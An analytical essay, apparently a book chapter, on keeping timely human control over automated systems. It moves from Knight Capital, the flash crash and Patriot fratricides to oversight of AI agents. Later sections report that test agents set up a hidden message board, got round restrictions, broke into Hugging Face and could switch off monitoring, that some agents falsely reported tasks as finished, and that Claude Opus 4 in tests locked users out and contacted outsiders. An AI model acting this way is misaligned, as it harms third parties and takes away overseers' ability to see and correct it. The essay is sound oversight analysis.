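An explanation within a few days helps the bank correct a wrongful freeze, but some machines do most of their damage in minutes. The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, argued that people can keep formal control of a machine but lose effective control because they react too slowly. For example, a driver with working brakes may still hit a wall before he can react to what he sees.

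Wiener added that people need to know when to stop the machine. He compared people who lack this knowledge to a patient with ataxia, who has healthy muscles but falls over because he can't sense his body's position. Even a long time to intervene may not be enough. A factory programmed to make as many bottles as possible could bankrupt its owner if he learns six months late that nobody is buying them.

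Wiener's evidence included draughts programs that had learned to beat their programmers. Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's program, published a reply in *Science* that September. According to the extract in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine has no will and that, rare malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions it seems to have belong to its programmer or follow from rules the programmer specified. In draft comments on another of Wiener's papers, Samuel (1981) still called the fears about automation "largely unjustified" and complained that Wiener's followers blamed computers for human failings.

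Samuel's reply is a good response to the suggestion that machines might develop purposes of their own, but it does not address the argument about speed. A program can follow its instructions exactly and still repeat a mistake a million times before anyone notices. However, if everything that comes out of a machine was put in by people, there is always someone who can be asked to explain it.

### How much damage a machine does before it stops

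A simple relation shows why speed matters:

harm before a stop = rate of harm × (detection time + decision time + shutdown time)

Detection time ends when someone realises that something is wrong, decision time when someone with authority orders a stop, and shutdown time when the machine stops. If the rate varies, the relation holds for the average rate. The relation does not include harm that continues after the machine stops, such as when accounts stay frozen until someone reopens them.

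Suppose the fictional bank's model retrains itself at midnight and starts freezing the accounts of 600 honest customers an hour. Staff notice at nine in the morning, managers take two hours to decide what to do, and engineers need another hour to switch the software off. In those 12 hours the bank freezes 7,200 accounts, at a cost of $1.44 million if each wrongful freeze costs $200. A stop button that worked instantly would spare only the last 600 customers, while an alarm at half past midnight would spare 5,100 if someone were on duty to respond to it.

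| Safeguard | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Alarm for unusual activity | Detection time |
| Rule, agreed in advance, about when to stop | Decision time |
| Kill switch, which shuts the system down at once | Shutdown time |
| Cap on actions per hour | Rate of harm |
| Automatic limit that blocks further actions | All three times, which become very short |
| Temporary pause | Rate of harm, which falls to zero while people investigate |

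### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares, lost more than $460 million because of a botched software update. These details come from the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), issued by the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings.

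Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Its servers still held Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter was designed to stop Power Peg once it had filled a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. The 2012 update was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag that had once switched it on. A technician copied the update to seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked his work. When orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server, they started Power Peg, which sent out orders without stopping.

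In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced more than 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute, although it became final only as Knight got rid of the unwanted shares.

Knight had people watching throughout. Starting at 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails containing the error message "Power Peg disabled", which gave them almost an hour and a half to find the fault before the market opened at 9:30. But Knight had not designed the e-mails as alerts, and staff generally did not read such messages. When trading began, senior employees saw a large position building up in one of the firm's accounts. Their monitoring tool didn't display the account's limit or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. They could see that something was wrong but couldn't quickly tell where the shares were coming from, which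 is close to the condition Wiener compared to ataxia.

Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technology staff tried to repair the router while it was still trading. In one attempt to stop the problem sooner, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Those servers then began running Power Peg as well, which increased the rate of harm.

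An automatic limit could have prevented almost all of the loss. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the shares were accumulating, but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. The firm built up $6.65 billion in positions over the 45 minutes, or about $2.5 million a second. At that average rate, a connected limit would have stopped the router within a second. If losses were proportional to the size of the positions, Knight would have lost about $140,000. The estimate is rough because the positions did not build up evenly and the account also held shares from other sources.

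The case supports Samuel, because Knight's own staff had written the code, moved the counter and reused the flag, so the system's behaviour came entirely from their instructions. It also supports Wiener, because they still could not stop the system in time.

### The flash crash and a five-second pause

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. The CFTC and SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, a joint report by the futures and stock market regulators, traced part of the fall to one large sale of E-Mini contracts, futures on the S&P 500 share index. The seller had set a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at a pace equal to 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, with no limit on price or time. High-frequency traders began passing contracts rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume,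 so the program sold faster and finished in about 20 minutes.

At 2:45 p.m. the exchange's software stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. The exchange had decided in advance what would trigger the pause, so nobody had to order it. CME Group, which runs the exchange, said in its *Statement on the Joint CFTC/SEC Report* (2010) that the pause let traders enter and change orders, which led to the rally that followed. CME reported elsewhere that the price rose from about 1,056 to 1,097 in the next three minutes. It has an interest in concluding that the pause worked, and nobody can observe what the price would have done without it. But an official advisory committee also thought the pause had worked well, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, though it added that five seconds might be too short after major news.

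Trouble in individual shares continued after the pause in the futures market. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved too far, which gave staff time to work out what was happening. Each firm protected itself, but together they removed most of the buyers, and some shares sold for a penny. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at extreme prices. Anyone who sets a limit for one system therefore has to consider what will happen if many others stop at the same time.

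### Who sets the limits

In November 2010 the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, usually called the market access rule. It requires a broker connected to an exchange to have pre-trade controls, which are software checks on each order before it reaches the market. The controls must be reasonably designed to block erroneous or duplicate orders and orders that would exceed the broker's preset credit or capital limits. The broker must also keep a written description of the controls and review them regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule.

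Many firms also have a kill switch, which cancels a system's outstanding orders and prevents new ones. EU rules have required one for algorithmic trading firms since 2018. A kill switch speeds up only the shutdown itself, so it helps little if staff don't know when to use it. Circuit breakers halt a whole market. In the United States, except late in the afternoon, trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A fall of 20% at any time ends trading for the day.

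These measures change who can fairly be asked to account for a failure. An employee watching $10 million disappear every minute has no time to weigh the consequences of disconnecting a router, but the people who set the system's limits had months to ask for advice, run tests and record their reasons. Wiener similarly wrote that people who use machines too fast to interrupt had "better be quite sure" that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really want.

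The Knight case shows how this can work. The SEC wrote little in its order about the technician who missed a server. It found that Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check his work, and that Knight had never considered, when reviewing its controls, what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The firm had also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because a trading desk accidentally used test data to produce real quotes. Knight fixed that fault without asking whether other systems could also send erroneous orders.

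Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. Knight's loss was about 38 times as large, so the penalty probably added little to the firm's incentive to be careful with its own money. The penalty matters more as an incentive to avoid harming others. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading while the price moved by over 10%, and some other investors got worse prices as a result.

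Certification can also become a formality. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive was supposed to certify that the firm's controls complied with the rule. He instead signed a statement that the firm had "processes" to comply, and did not notice the difference. Eight senior employees had signed statements with a similar mistake, and the firm was still adding important systems to the written description of its controls. Everyone who signed believed that Knight was complying. The rule made the chief executive answerable while there was still time to act, but he could sign without finding out whether the controls would work.

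### Whether trading halts work

The best-known recent test came in March 2020, when fear of the pandemic triggered four market-wide trading halts in the United States in eight trading days. A working group of exchange representatives and industry advisers studied the halts at the SEC's request. Its *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concluded that they had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. This is useful evidence, but the exchanges were assessing their own rules. All four halts also came during one crisis, while governments and central banks were taking emergency measures, so the effect of the halts is hard to isolate.

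Halts might also make a fall worse. An investor who fears that trading is about to stop has a reason to sell at once, and if enough investors do so, their selling triggers the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect. In Avanidhar Subrahmanyam's 1994 theoretical model, traders bring their trades forward as the price approaches the level that triggers a halt, which makes a halt more likely.

China's experience in January 2016 fits this account. Its new circuit breaker stopped trading for 15 minutes after a fall of 5% and closed the market for the day after a fall of 7%. On 7 January, shares fell 5% within a quarter of an hour of the opening. The fall reached 7% within a couple of minutes of trading resuming, and the market closed less than half an hour after it had opened. The circuit breaker had now closed the market twice in its first week. The regulator suspended it that day and acknowledged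 a magnet effect. Prices might have fallen anyway, since investors were already worried about the economy and the currency. But the design gave them a strong reason to sell quickly, because after the first halt a further drop of two percentage points would trap them until the next day. In the United States, the second halt comes six points after the first and lasts only 15 minutes.

The evidence supports using halts to interrupt a runaway process, especially one driven by machines reacting to each other. It gives less support to the claim that any halt is better than none. Whoever sets the limit has to predict how people will behave as they approach it, and forecasters face the same difficulty when their predictions change behaviour.

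### When waiting is dangerous

Market halts are based on the assumption that stopping is fairly safe. The fictional bank could limit its software to 100 freezes an hour, but in a real wave of fraud the cap would let criminals empty accounts. In missile defence, waiting can kill the people the system is meant to protect.

The Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks and classifies incoming objects and can launch missiles to destroy them, either automatically or with an operator's approval. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. They destroyed a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both crew members, and an American F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot. In a third incident, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to it.

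A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Defense Department, reviewed the Patriot's performance and published a summary in January 2005. It judged the Patriot a success against ballistic missiles. The batteries had engaged all nine that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight confirmed successes and one probable. But the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly, and the batteries were not well enough connected to other sensors to show operators what was in the sky around them. The task force also criticised the way the Patriot operated, which was largely automatic, with operators trained by the army to trust its software. That approach made sense against a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired few missiles and many coalition aircraft were in the air.

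Base rates explain much of the danger. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,500 for every missile the Patriots engaged. If the Patriots wrongly fired on one sortie in 20,000, they would destroy about two friendly aircraft.

According to the British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado, the Patriot had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar, flying straight at the battery. The Patriot crew interrogated it electronically and got no reply, probably because of a fault in the Tornado's identification equipment. They had about a minute to decide, and waiting could have killed them if it was a missile. They fired in what they believed was self-defence. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

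This crew already had the authority to refuse, so giving it to them would have changed nothing. Automation bias may have played a part, but they also had little independent information to check the software's answer against. The inquiry found that the criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad because they covered weapons from all over the world, rather than only those Iraq was likely to have. The crew's training had not concentrated on spotting false alarms, and the battery was operating without its own communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States. People had made all of these choices before the Tornado appeared on the screen, when stopping to think carried far less risk.

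The task force wanted operators to have more control, better displays and better training. These changes help if operators have time to act. Against a large attack, the army may still have to let the Patriot fire automatically, so commanders would have to decide beforehand which kinds of target, in which places, justify the risk.

### Time as a condition of control

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) turns this concern into a general claim about institutions. It says identifiable people have control only if they can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and prevent or interrupt the action "while intervention can still alter the outcome", and must answer for failing to do so. Authority, information and independence are of little use if people can use them only when it is too late, so people can control an irreversible action only before it happens.

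Their paper proposes that each company developing advanced AI publish how long it took to build a new system and how long independent reviewers took to check it. Each company would also publish a rule, fixed in advance, for what reviewers must finish before the next step begins. The paper cites OpenAI as an example of delay. Its engineers saw some unauthorised activity by AI agents in May 2026 but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. In the terms used above, detection took about two months, even though the company had full access to its own systems.

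Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed rule moves human judgement into choosing and measuring the trigger rather than removing it, as Knight's unconnected $2 million limit and the Patriot's broad criteria illustrate. They also accept that a long review can be bad, so the published times cannot show that a system is safe. Their argument rests on older theories of control and accountability and on comparisons with other industries, and they don't claim to have shown that their proposals will work.

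The claim that control requires time is still persuasive, because a list of people's powers leaves out whether they have time to use them. People also need information, since the Patriot crew could have used their minute better if they had known more. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore ask organisations to name who can stop a system and to show that someone has used the stop or tested it under independent observation. Knight could have run such a test on any weekend before August 2012 by feeding its router faulty orders on a closed network and timing how long staff took to shut the router down.

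## AI agents: setting limits before they act

Knight's faulty router repeated one mistake about 1,500 times a second, and a single working limit could have stopped it. An AI agent is harder to limit because it chooses its own steps, and each step may look reasonable. Baum and colleagues illustrate this with the case of the research group leader whose agent leaked a manuscript. Her agent handles dozens of items an hour, sorting her messages, drafting routine replies, scheduling meetings, declining requests that seem unimportant and sending her the ones that need her attention.

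### Why approval and monitoring both struggle

Suppose the agent handles 40 items an hour for eight hours. If the group leader took 30 seconds to approve each one, she would spend two hours and 40 minutes a day on approvals, and might as well answer the email herself. If she only watched, she would see hundreds of small decisions, nearly all of them sensible.

The harm may appear only when someone adds the decisions up. In one of Baum and colleagues' examples, the agent has a good reason, such as a full diary, for each meeting it declines. But students tend to ask at short notice, so their requests for supervision lose out to appointments that journalists and collaborators made earlier. If 100 people ask for a meeting in one week, 25 of them students, and the agent declines 14 students and 6 others, it has refused 56% of the students and 8% of everyone else. The group leader would never have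 agreed to those rates, but she could have read any one of the 14 refusals without objecting.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a similar pattern in a small business. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude found drinks that employees wanted, but it sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to people who asked, and the business lost money. An improved version later lost more than $1,000 at the offices of the *Wall Street Journal* and gave away a games console. Shops often offer discounts, so a manager who approved them one by one might not have noticed the problem until the money ran out.

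Delegation makes an agent's total commitments even harder to see. An agent told to organise a conference may have one sub-agent arrange hotels and another arrange speakers. The person who approved the plan has not approved the messages the sub-agents send, and each sub-agent may lack the information to notice that together they have promised more money than the budget allows.

### Writing an agenda for the agent

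Anticipatory oversight moves most of the human effort to before and after the agent acts. In Baum and colleagues' version, the user specifies an agenda, lets the agent act under it, inspects what happened and revises the agenda for the next round. They build on the engineer Thomas Sheridan's account of supervisory control, in which a person plans a task, teaches it to the machine, monitors, intervenes and learns from the result. Because people are bad at monitoring for long periods, Baum and colleagues put more weight on planning, teaching and learning.

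The agenda contains four kinds of instruction. For the secretary agent, they might look like this:

- *Purposes.* Keep correspondence moving, and put students' progress ahead of publicity when the two conflict.
- *Authorisation boundaries.* The agent may decline meetings but may not send unpublished work outside the group.
- *Considerations.* Where no rule settles a case, the agent should give weight to the group leader's duty to supervise her students and to her colleagues' trust that drafts stay private.
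- *Escalation conditions.* The agent must ask her when a case is new, uncertain or important, and when it has declined three supervision requests in a week.

With the last condition, she would hear about the problem after three refusals instead of 14. Anticipatory oversight therefore still sometimes puts a human in the loop, but the agenda specifies in advance when this happens.

A human secretary would need far fewer written instructions. She would learn from colleagues that students matter, and her employer could ask whether she understood why. Baum and colleagues point out that an agent has not learned professional norms this way, and that a conversation may not reliably change how it behaves. The group leader therefore has to write down commitments that she would normally leave unsaid. Many come from her roles as a supervisor, an employee and a recipient of research funding, and these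 commitments can conflict, for example when a student needs help on the day a report to the funder is due.

She can't write a rule for everything, because rules have exceptions that nobody anticipates. For example, a sensible rule to decline unknown journalists fails when one of them turns out to be an old collaborator. Baum and colleagues therefore want the agenda to record the reasons behind the rules, so that exceptions can be recognised.

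The group leader's agenda constrains the agent's work only if at least one of three kinds of mechanism enforces it. Training can make the underlying model more likely to follow such instructions. Restrictions built into the agent can disable tools it should not use. External restrictions, such as a sealed computing environment, apply regardless of what the model produces.

At the inspection stage, she looks for patterns as well as single errors. She may discover a commitment she had never written down or a conflict she left the agent to settle. A student may object to a rule she thought was fair. She can do some inspections at the end of each day and others every few months, when her own responsibilities may have changed.

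### Tracking and tracing

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out a theory of meaningful human control, with two conditions that can be used to judge whether the agenda really gives her control. The first, *tracking*, requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so that it would behave differently if those reasons were different. The second, *tracing*, which the bank's hurried reviewers did not meet, requires someone to understand the system and be in a position to take moral responsibility for it.

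Tracking resembles the counterfactual test for statistical evidence, and the group leader can test for it. If she changes the agenda to give students priority and the agent keeps refusing them at the same rate, her agenda isn't controlling the agent.

A system can track immediate reasons well and still miss broader ones. Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci give the example of a self-driving car that brakes and merges correctly but ignores the driver's wish to get home safely rather than quickly. Similarly, the secretary agent responds to a full diary but misses the commitment to students. Baum and colleagues designed the agenda mainly to convey these broader reasons.

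### Four ways to fail

Baum and colleagues describe four failures, which point to different people:

- In a *specification failure*, the agenda leaves out something that the user's role required, and she has to answer for the omission.
- In a *translation failure*, the system cannot turn a good agenda into a form the agent can follow. It might keep the ban on sharing drafts but lose the exception for co-authors. The provider answers for this.
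- In a *compliance failure*, the agent does not follow the agenda while it is acting. The provider answers here too, because enforcement depends on the system's design.
- In an *inspection failure*, nobody compares the results with the agenda. The user answers if she skipped the check, and the provider if it gave her records that no one could read.

Compliance failures are common enough to worry about. *Agents of Chaos*, a 2026 study cited by Baum and colleagues, recorded eleven kinds of failure when researchers attacked working agents to find their weaknesses. In some cases, agents reported a task as finished when it was not. Such false reports also undermine the inspection, since the user may have little else to read.

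One objection is that the method creates an illusion of control. A written agenda, a log and a schedule of reviews look reassuring even if they have no effect, just as Knight's $2 million limit did although no automated control enforced it. Baum and colleagues accept this danger, but reply that their conditions make the illusion easier to recognise and that the user remains answerable even if she has completed all the paperwork.

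That helps only if somebody checks, and the organisation using the agent may prefer not to know. An outsider could run a better test by posing as a fictional colleague and asking the agent for an unpublished manuscript. Compliance has failed if the agent sends it, and inspection has also failed if the group leader doesn't notice at her next review.

The method also takes time, and an overworked user will probably do it badly. Baum and colleagues conclude that organisations should put off using a high-risk agent if it cannot meet the conditions for anticipatory oversight. They think the evidence suggests that current agents mostly do not meet these conditions.

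### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The tests measured how well the agents could find and exploit software weaknesses, and OpenAI ran them with reduced safeguards. OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

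| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents on an improvised message board |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices the board and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff trace it to the board but let the evaluation continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, and its repairs wipe the board |
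| 8 July | Agents have rebuilt the board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to the agents and then to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish reports |

About 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). Axios reports that they ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets belonging to OpenAI. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data. It locked away the model mainly responsible and delayed the training of its most advanced models.

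The first message came 68 days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests. Slow detection explains only part of that delay. One team had seen the board within about two weeks, and on 27 June, 14 days before the intrusion began, staff had an alert, knew where it came from and decided not to stop. The leaders who dealt with the incident of 5 July did not understand what the board meant, although colleagues had already seen it in use. OpenAI needed a rule, agreed beforehand, that evaluations stop when separate agents are found communicating, because more sensors would not have fixed these failures.

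Hugging Face had to protect itself in the meantime. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and heard that they had already been cancelled.

Baum and colleagues' theory does not cover agents that negotiate with each other, but the four failures it describes still help classify what went wrong. The specification gave agents no safe way to give up. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the incident. An obvious escalation condition would have been to stop and report after a fixed amount of effort.

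Training had also taught agents some of the wrong lessons, which is close to a translation failure. OpenAI found that agents had sometimes earned rewards after getting round restrictions, and that this may have reinforced the habit. On compliance, one agent described the attack in its working notes as "arguably unauthorized". Another agent paused over whether to run code on Hugging Face's systems, but a third agent then gave the go-ahead, with a six-minute deadline. This looked like escalation, but no person gave the approval. The inspection failures were those of May and June.

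### Who gets to ask the questions

OpenAI published a long account within seven weeks of the intrusion and let outside researchers investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

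Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period covers the agents' actions but not the weeks in which employees misjudged the warnings. The public therefore depends mainly on OpenAI for an account of the human decisions. Under Bovens's definition of accountability, a forum must be able to ask its own questions, but here OpenAI, the actor, chose the investigators and the dates.

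The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR proposes having independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models and analyse the training data. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, left their test environments or faked results.

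A court can compel a company to disclose information it would rather withhold. In a suit filed on 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and misleading people about its safety practices. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes him as calling the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". Those incidents are the 80 times OpenAI itself had reported losing control of agents in testing, not confirmed attacks. The company replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

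The complaint also covers events in June, when OpenAI models accessed a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports the allegation that the models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites. The suit was filed 139 to 168 days after the access, depending on the day in June. OpenAI said in October that it had notified affected organisations. If these included the Australian authorities, they were told within five months of the access. People who use a government portal cannot monitor a company's tests on another continent, so they need someone else to tell them what happened.

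No court has yet ruled on California's claims. The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents once, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 together, a small sum for OpenAI. The state is also asking for a court order that changes how the company tests its models, which matters much more.

### Other places to put the limits

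Many developers grade human approval by risk. OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator asked its user to confirm actions with real consequences, required the user to watch it on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some tasks. Under graduated autonomy, a more general version of this approach, an organisation relaxes the approvals as an agent proves reliable. This lets people focus on the actions that most need review. Grading by risk would not have helped the students, though, because declining a meeting is low-risk and anyone can reverse it. An agent's good record on ordinary tasks may also reveal little about how it handles impossible ones, which caused most of the trouble at OpenAI.

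Nannini and colleagues would first list what an agent can do outside its own software, the data it moves, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. That list determines which duties apply under EU law. An agent that screens job applications is high-risk under the AI Act, while one that answers customers' questions usually isn't. They also want the limits on an agent's access to sit outside the model, where nothing the model writes can change them. Like Baum and colleagues, they reach a strict conclusion: high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently satisfy the Act. An inventory is a sensible first step, but Hugging Face would not have appeared on OpenAI's list of connected systems, and such a list protects outsiders only if something enforces it.

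Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the Act suits agents at all. Lawmakers assumed that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable and that each company in the chain has a distinct role. Many agents also fall outside the high-risk category, so the oversight duty in Article 14 does not apply to them. Baum and colleagues argue that the article's wording allows for anticipatory oversight. Both views can be right, because Article 14 could suit agents well but apply to few of them.

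They also criticise regulators for relying on occasional checks, and the events at OpenAI support that criticism. An inspector who visited in April and again in August would have missed all of those events, from the first message to the last repair.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) makes a more ambitious proposal, a register that would link every agent to an identified person or company. Software would check each of the agent's acts against machine-readable legal terms as it happens, and a "legal kill switch" could withdraw the agent's authority. Unlike the other proposals, the register would let a stranger who encountered an agent find out who was responsible for it. Hugging Face disclosed its attack four days before OpenAI made the connection.

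However, the agents there used other people's credentials, and an agent that does so appears under someone else's name. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework as one of its limits, and they have not yet tested it in practice. Their legal argument is more immediately useful. Liability generally depends on whether a company could foresee the kind of harm, not the exact way it came about. They argue that, after so many published incidents, an agent's unpredictability is itself part of the foreseeable risk. This gives Matthias's critics some legal support and makes OpenAI's reply to California look weaker, since every laboratory can foresee a problem that they have all identified.

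### Monitors that block the next step

People cannot read everything that 1,200 agents write, so companies increasingly use monitors. A monitor is a second program, often an AI model, that examines what an agent is doing or planning and can raise an alarm or block the next step. OpenAI is putting more computing power into monitoring the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. A monitor that blocks a step because of this text acts pre-emptively against a system, so the arithmetic of base rates applies.

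Suppose a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, of which 100 would be harmful. A monitor that catches 95% of those and blocks 0.1% of the rest will stop 95 harmful actions and about 1,000 harmless ones. Its precision is about 9%, similar to the fictional bank's precision under the loose threshold.

That figure is much easier to accept here. Holding an email for ten minutes usually does little harm, though it can if the email contains a job application due at noon. The company can also check whether the monitor was right by copying the agent into a sealed environment, letting it continue several times and counting how often it does what the monitor predicted. Nobody can do that with the furniture seller. The company would still need to treat the results with some caution, because an agent may behave differently if it detects a test.

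An agent must also be unable to disable its monitor. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) notes that, according to the complaint, OpenAI reported in October that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and switch monitoring off. A heading in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) claims that the safeguards on its public products would have recognised the incident as unsafe. If so, the company was testing its most capable models with weaker protection than it gives its customers. Recognising the incident might not have been enough, since staff had an alert on 27 June and carried on.

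Blaming a monitor for a mistake makes the computer a scapegoat, because three decisions by people lie behind the mistake. A vendor built the monitor and made claims about its accuracy, somebody chose the threshold, and somebody decided what should happen after an alarm. The vendor should answer if the monitor performs worse than promised. Whoever set the threshold should answer for the misses and false alarms it was bound to produce, including to the applicant whose email arrived after noon. If an alarm sounds and nobody acts, the managers who assigned the staff and wrote their instructions are responsible. OpenAI made all three decisions itself, so there should be less dispute about who must explain them.

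### Agents that report their users

An agent can also take pre-emptive action against the person using it. Anthropic reported this in May 2025 in the system card for Claude Opus 4, which describes the model's tests and risks. In some tests, the company gave the model evidence of serious wrongdoing, control of a computer and an instruction such as "take initiative". The model frequently took drastic steps, including locking users out of systems and sending mass emails to journalists and the police. In one example, it wrote to American regulators to report a fictional drug company for falsifying clinical trial results. Anthropic warned that the behaviour could misfire if the model had incomplete or misleading information, and advised users to be careful with such instructions.

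*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025) tested models from several developers in staged cases of misconduct and found that reporting rates varied widely between model families. Reporting rose substantially when the instructions urged the agent to act morally, and fell when the agent had a more complex task or more tools and a detailed procedure to follow. Whether an agent reports someone therefore depends partly on how the user or her employer happened to word the instructions, which is a poor basis for such a serious decision.

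Suppose the fictional bank uses an agent to prepare its reports to a regulator. The agent finds a file showing that the software wrongly froze 9,990 accounts, and a later draft that gives the number as 999. Someone may be deceiving the regulator, and the agent may be the only one to have read both files, much as a therapist may be the only person to hear a threat. Employees who notice such things often keep quiet for fear of losing their jobs, a risk the agent doesn't face. If the agent only refuses to finish the report, someone else can finish it, and the customers may never find out.

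But 999 is also the number of honest customers the bank would freeze under its strict threshold. Perhaps the bank changed the threshold and the second file describes the new system. An employee could ask a colleague, but the agent has only the documents people have given it. A rival could plant a false document to provoke a report. Thousands of firms may use the same model, so one flaw in its judgement could produce the same false accusation in many places at once. The accused could question only the provider, which would never have seen the files.

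In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic told the model to treat reporting severe misconduct to outsiders without permission as essentially ruled out for now. Anthropic accepted that such reporting could be right in principle once Claude had tried everything else, but it judged that Claude's judgement is not yet good enough, that mistakes could be serious, and that society has no arrangements for handling such reports.

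That seems right for outside reports, and the case against locking users out is even stronger, because a lockout penalises them before anyone has checked the facts. These objections do not rule out telling someone inside the organisation. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent suspected another of uploading malicious files and refused to take part, according to an extract quoted in the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*. Its refusal did not end the attack, but an instruction to alert a named employee might have.

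An internal report can be one of the escalation conditions in an agent's agenda. The bank would tell its staff in advance that the agent may make such reports, and a person would investigate before anyone faced consequences. But the person who receives the report may have ordered the fraud. The bank could name a second recipient, such as the head of its audit committee, and lawmakers could make this mandatory. EU law already requires larger employers to provide channels for human staff to report wrongdoing.
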